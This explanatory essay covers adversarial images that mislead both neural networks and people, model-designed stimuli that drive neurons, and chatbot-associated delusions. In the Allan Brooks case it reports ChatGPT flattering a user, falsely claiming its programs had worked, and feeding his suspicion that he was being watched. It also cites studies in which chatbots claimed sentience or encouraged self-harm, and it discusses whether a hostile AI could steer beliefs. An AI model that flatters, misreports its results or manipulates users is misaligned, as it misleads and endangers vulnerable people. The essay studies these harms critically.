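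### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a vision system misreads it. An attacker usually starts with an artificial neural network, a program that has learned to name what is in a photograph. The attacker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, shifts all the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, and repeats this while keeping the total change small. The network may then label an elephant a clock with high confidence, while a person still sees an elephant with faint noise.

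In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether pictures altered to fool image-recognition networks also mislead people. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because a picture that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. 38 people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

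People made more mistakes with the altered pictures. To check that the alterations weren't just spoiling the photographs, the team also added them upside down, which hardly affects a network. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the normal alteration than with the upside-down one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers for a picture, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the answer the team was aiming for more often than chance would predict.

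*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alterations raised the error rate of what appear to be the same 38 people by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. When 50 other people judged cats and dogs with no time limit, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. Some of that difference may be because the alterations covered useful parts of the animal.

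The team then ran three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, with smaller alterations and no limit on viewing time. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Sometimes the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette, and they still had to pick the more cat-like version. Their choices matched the networks' about 54% of the time in one experiment and 56% in the other two, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

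Even the smallest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 levels of brightness out of 256, had an effect. With this alteration, people in the omelette experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that the team had not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time.

When the team showed these people a single altered picture and asked what was in it, they made few mistakes, so they were not seeing cats. The alteration influenced their choice between two versions of a photograph only when they had no other reason to prefer either one.

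Researchers had earlier claimed that people and networks misread the same pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between the two fell almost to chance once they controlled for which pictures and answers the experimenters had chosen. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The omelette experiment partly answers this objection, because people looking at the same pair changed their choice when the question changed, so they can't simply have been picking the odder-looking picture.

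### Dogs that people report as birds

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much bigger effects by using networks trained on adversarial images until small alterations affected them much less. To fool such a network, an alteration has to change features that also matter more to people.

The size of an alteration is the distance between the original picture and the altered one. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of up to 30 doesn't change what people see. In the experiment, 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine kinds of animal. With alterations of size 30 made with the best network, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations were meant to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the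 time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

An alteration of size 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels on average, so these pictures were changed more than any in the omelette experiment. They also contain features that people can recognise. Arguably, the network drew a faint bird over the dog, and people who answered "bird" saw it correctly. The result is still surprising, because nobody had known that such a faint drawing would be enough to change people's answers.

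The 2023 result also bears on a question that Elsayed and colleagues left open, which is why their pictures mostly stopped working when people had time to look. They suggested that human vision might be fundamentally more robust than a network's, or that it might have weaknesses their networks couldn't find. The 2023 result favours the second explanation, at least for short looks, since the effect was about the same whether people saw the pictures for a tenth of a second or eight tenths. The experiment didn't test whether the effect persists when people can study a picture for a minute.

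### Choosing pictures and sentences to drive the brain

Other researchers try to change the activity of particular neurons or brain regions. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the usual method. Researchers show an animal many pictures, record how its neurons respond, and train a network to predict those responses. They then use the network to design a picture that should strongly excite a chosen neuron, and show it to the animal to test the prediction.

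In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used designed pictures to control the activity of neurons in three macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while the monkeys viewed both natural-looking and designed pictures. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, says that the natural-looking pictures showed 640 arrangements of objects such as boats, faces and fruit on random backgrounds. The designed pictures, which were abstract patterns, pushed chosen groups of neurons beyond the activity that the natural-looking pictures produced, and could to some extent excite one group while keeping its neighbours quiet.

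In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute and colleagues scanned the brains of people reading 1,000 sentences and trained a GPT-based model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond. They then used the model to pick new sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses, and the sentences had those effects in new people. The strength of the response depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. The language areas apparently do more processing on an odd sentence, but that doesn't make the reader any more likely to obey it.

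Later work made the method more precise. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses "digital twins", models that imitate individual neurons in a monkey's visual system. The researchers ran more than a million pictures through the twins to find those that should excite or quieten each neuron most. In mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared designed variants of the picture that most excites a neuron with randomly altered ones. The random variants were closer to the original, pixel for pixel, but produced only 55% of the response, so the details chosen using the model mattered more than overall similarity.

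*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* extends the approach to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, using pictures designed to produce strong responses in models of people's amygdalas. A strong response in a model is only a prediction about a person's brain, and even a strong response in the real amygdala would not be enough to predict what the person would do.

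### Why a brain is a harder target

Someone who has a network's parameters can calculate in one step how changing each pixel would affect the network's output. Each picture in the animal experiment was 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values. The computer worked out the best direction to change all of them in one step and repeated this hundreds of times or more. It still finished a batch of 100 pictures within five minutes on one chip.

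Nobody can read a brain's parameters, so an attacker would have to show pictures to a living viewer and measure what happens. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* describes experiments in which monkeys saw four pictures a second. If an attacker changed one value at a time at that speed, a single step would take

150,528 ÷ 4 ≈ 37,600 seconds, or about 10½ hours

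Neurons also respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, so the V4 recordings average the responses over 31 to 51 showings of each picture. With 40 showings per picture, one step would take more than 17 days.

A sensible attacker would search more efficiently than by changing one value at a time. In the same monkey experiments, a program searched among pictures that an image generator could make, using a single neuron's firing to decide which to try next, without a model of the neuron. But the monkeys had electrodes implanted in their brains and had to keep their eyes on the screen. An attacker would get much less feedback from a stranger on the internet, perhaps a click or a few seconds spent on a page.

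An attacker can also copy a network and restart it after every failure without its owner noticing. People remember the last attempt, get tired and can look away, and after enough strange pictures they will wonder what is going on.

The practical alternative is to design the picture on a network and hope that it also works on people, as all the adversarial-image experiments did. It works better the more closely the network resembles human vision. Gaziv and colleagues found that pictures typically had to be altered about twice as much to affect people as to affect a similar network. They expect that more human-like models exist, so people's greater resistance may shrink as models improve. They also don't know which of these weaknesses everyone shares and which vary from person to person, which matters much more to someone who has to get past one guard than to someone who wants to influence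 a crowd.

### From seeing to doing

No picture in these experiments made people do something they had decided against. The participants had agreed to press buttons, and the alterations affected only which button they pressed. People identifying an animal at a glance lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas a guard has instructions and time to think.

Veerabadran and colleagues worry about a milder danger: someone could alter a politician's photograph to make them look more trustworthy. They tested whether alterations made pictures look more like cats, bottles and other physical things, so the effect on trustworthiness is still a guess. If it were as small as the effect of their faintest alterations, 520 out of 1,000 people who otherwise had no preference would choose the altered face, instead of 500. That could matter in a very close election, but most voters know more about a candidate than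 one photograph.

An experiment in which people lose money by obeying the picture would give better evidence of control. Researchers could pay participants not to press a button, then show them a picture designed to make them press it and let them look for as long as they liked. Other participants would see the same alteration upside down. If the first group pressed the button more often, and the result held up with new people, it would be the first sign that the "complete control" in the forum writer's ranking of persuasive powers might be more than fiction. A simpler first step would be to repeat the Save the Children test without any conversation, showing everyone the same photograph but altering it for half of them, to see whether that half gives more.

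## Chatbots and delusions: the effect of long conversations

In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of one short conversation with an AI had worn off ten months later. Some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several weeks, and a few of them have developed delusions. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that a person keeps even when the evidence contradicts it.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

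On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He had no history of mental illness. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for about 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the world's encryption. He later gave his whole chat history to the New York Times, which counted 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT (its investigation is reprinted in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*). ChatGPT wrote about 500 times as much as the AI did in a typical persuasion experiment.

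The conversation started normally. Then Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". According to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*, ChatGPT was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy within 36 messages of the first question about pi. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for such reality checks more than 50 times.

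ChatGPT first wrote real programs to test the theory on codes. When these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked, and Brooks didn't know enough mathematics or programming to notice. It then told him to warn the authorities and drafted messages, which he sent to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because the discovery was so serious, and that an intelligence agency was probably watching him. By then he was eating and sleeping badly and smoking more cannabis than usual. Several friends found the story exciting and encouraged him. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but ChatGPT told Brooks that his brother was wrong.

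Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On 24 May, still troubled that no expert had replied, he opened a new Gemini chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He then spent half an hour copying each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that none of it was true.

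Brooks was devastated and went into therapy. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, which had not yet filed a defence when Milton's article came out in March 2026. WAER (2026) reports that another user, who believed he had to rescue his own chatbot, recognised himself a few paragraphs into the article about Brooks.

### How agreement builds on itself

The usual explanation starts with chatbots' tendency to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Chatbots learn it from training on people's ratings of their replies, because people tend to prefer replies that praise them.

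A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. If it praises a vague idea, the user feels encouraged and makes a bolder claim, and the next reply builds on both the praise and the claim. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who add to a scene instead of stopping it. By that comparison, telling Brooks to get some sleep would have interrupted a scene about a world-changing discovery. ChatGPT wrote about 92% of the words, so it was mostly building on its own enthusiastic replies. In early 2025 OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature that carried details from old chats into new ones, so a new chat was no longer a fresh start.

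Meanwhile other people's influence weakens. The user spends less time with them, and the chatbot can supply a reason to ignore whatever they say.

The New York Times tested part of this explanation. It gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short stretches of Brooks's conversation, each under 20 messages, and had them write the next reply. Both replied much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. Gemini supported the theory when it joined partway through, but had rejected it when Brooks described it neutrally. The newspaper thinks Gemini correctly rejected the theory because it was new to the story. But Gemini had also been new to the story when Brooks first consulted it, so the neutral wording probably mattered as well.

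This test used one man's transcript. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of possible mechanisms, says that little is known about exactly how such delusions develop. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also call their account provisional. They think that sycophancy and made-up facts do the most harm to users who are already vulnerable.

### What chat logs show

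The most detailed evidence comes from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 such users, many of whom came from a support group. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The team drew up 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the human majority 78% of the time.

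The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of theirs, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely to become romantic.

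When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained most of the messages. Users had an average of about 250 conversations each. The study has no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and were not harmed, so it can't show which of these behaviours is dangerous. It also can't show how common such cases are, because the team looked for people who had been harmed.

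Anthropic, by contrast, had a huge sample but only a brief look at each person. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale for how far they could distort the user's view of reality. In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, the rating was severe, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief.

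Claude rarely invented the false belief. It much more often agreed with something the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on that. Most of these conversations escalated. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted on such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions, as the explanation based on training predicts.

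These rates are rough. The team compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The team also looked at each conversation separately, so it would have missed a belief that grew over several chats. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it.

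### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so, as The Decoder calculated, the estimate comes to

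800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

This doesn't show that ChatGPT made 560,000 people ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so 800 million people chosen at random would include more than 2.5 million who have it. Many people with such illnesses presumably use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and some will mention their symptoms to it. To find out whether ChatGPT causes additional cases, researchers would have to know how many of its users would have had these symptoms without it.

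The count may also include many healthy people, for the same reason that searching mostly sound code produces many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this. If its system wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, that would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. But the system must also miss some people who are ill, and a weekly figure leaves out anyone whose symptoms appeared in a different week. Georgetown Law (2025) complains that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or promise regular updates, so outsiders can't tell whether the count is too high or too low.

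### Cause, trigger or coincidence

Clinicians disagree even about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of his chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to his long hours, his lack of food and sleep, and his cannabis use, which can itself cause psychosis. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks says he had smoked for decades without trouble. The definition of a delusion slightly supports the therapist's view, because Brooks kept asking whether the theory was real and gave it up within an hour or so of getting a good answer. But Vasan was judging his whole condition, not just how firmly he held the belief.

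Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 media reports of such cases for the journal *Lancet Psychiatry*. He concluded that chatbots may reinforce delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis". According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, one reason is that there is no evidence so far linking chatbots to other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. (A news report on the same paper, Israel National News' *Study warns chatbot may cause hallucinations*, gets this wrong in its headline.)

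Many researchers doubt that a chatbot can create delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and a paper from 1919 described patients who believed a machine was controlling them. Some of today's patients might have become ill at the same time even without a chatbot, but with different delusions.

Others think chatbots do more than provide the theme of a delusion. tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom* quotes Dominic Oliver of Oxford, who thinks symptoms may worsen faster when something answers back and tries to build a relationship. Ragy Girgis of Columbia University worries about people who half believe something strange. If they become fully convinced, they have a psychotic disorder, which is hard to reverse. On this view, a chatbot could make the difference for someone who would otherwise have stayed uncertain, even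 though it did not create the vulnerability.

One published case shows how causes can combine. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties and attributes his mania to a substance. The chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradict medical advice, though it didn't start the episode.

Clinics have so far reported few cases. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier review of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, October 2026) reported on a study of health records at a large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Of these cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis. We would expect this if chatbots trigger psychosis in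 vulnerable people, but also if people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots to discuss their strange new ideas, so the figure doesn't settle the dispute.

### Whether anyone could steer it

A hacker or a hostile AI would need to choose both the victim and what the victim came to believe. In the cases so far, nobody appears to have chosen either. OpenAI did not want Brooks to believe in a new kind of mathematics, and the idea developed from his own remark. Other users ended up in love with a chatbot, or convinced that they were prophets.

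Some outcomes recurred, though. About half of the 19 users in the chat-log study developed pseudoscientific theories, and about half discussed whether AI is sentient. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that chatbots steer towards strange outcomes "that nobody asked for", even though they can explain why this is wrong. A tendency to flatter would explain the grandiose theories just as well, without any goal beyond pleasing the user. It would explain the claims of sentience less well, unless users were hoping to hear them.

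The chatbots also got people to act. Brooks bought a subscription, changed his LinkedIn profile and wrote to government agencies on ChatGPT's advice. Some Claude users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it. But these users had asked for advice and mostly wanted to follow it.

None of these studies tested whether a model could lead people over several weeks to a belief that somebody had chosen beforehand. The persuasion experiments gave the AI a side to argue, but only for one short conversation. OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT also hints that deliberate steering might work. The company says the retraining cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If training can make a model less likely to confirm delusions, it could presumably also make a model more likely to confirm them, and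 perhaps to encourage a particular belief.

Such a model would probably fail against one particular guard, as would the flashes in the Pokémon broadcast. Even if ChatGPT had caused every case in OpenAI's estimate, it would have affected only about one user in 1,400 in a given week. An attacker who picked someone vulnerable would still need that person to keep coming back for weeks without colleagues or family stepping in.

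ChatGPT also kept urging Brooks to contact experts, which a deliberate manipulator would not have done. He opened the new Gemini chat because those experts didn't reply.
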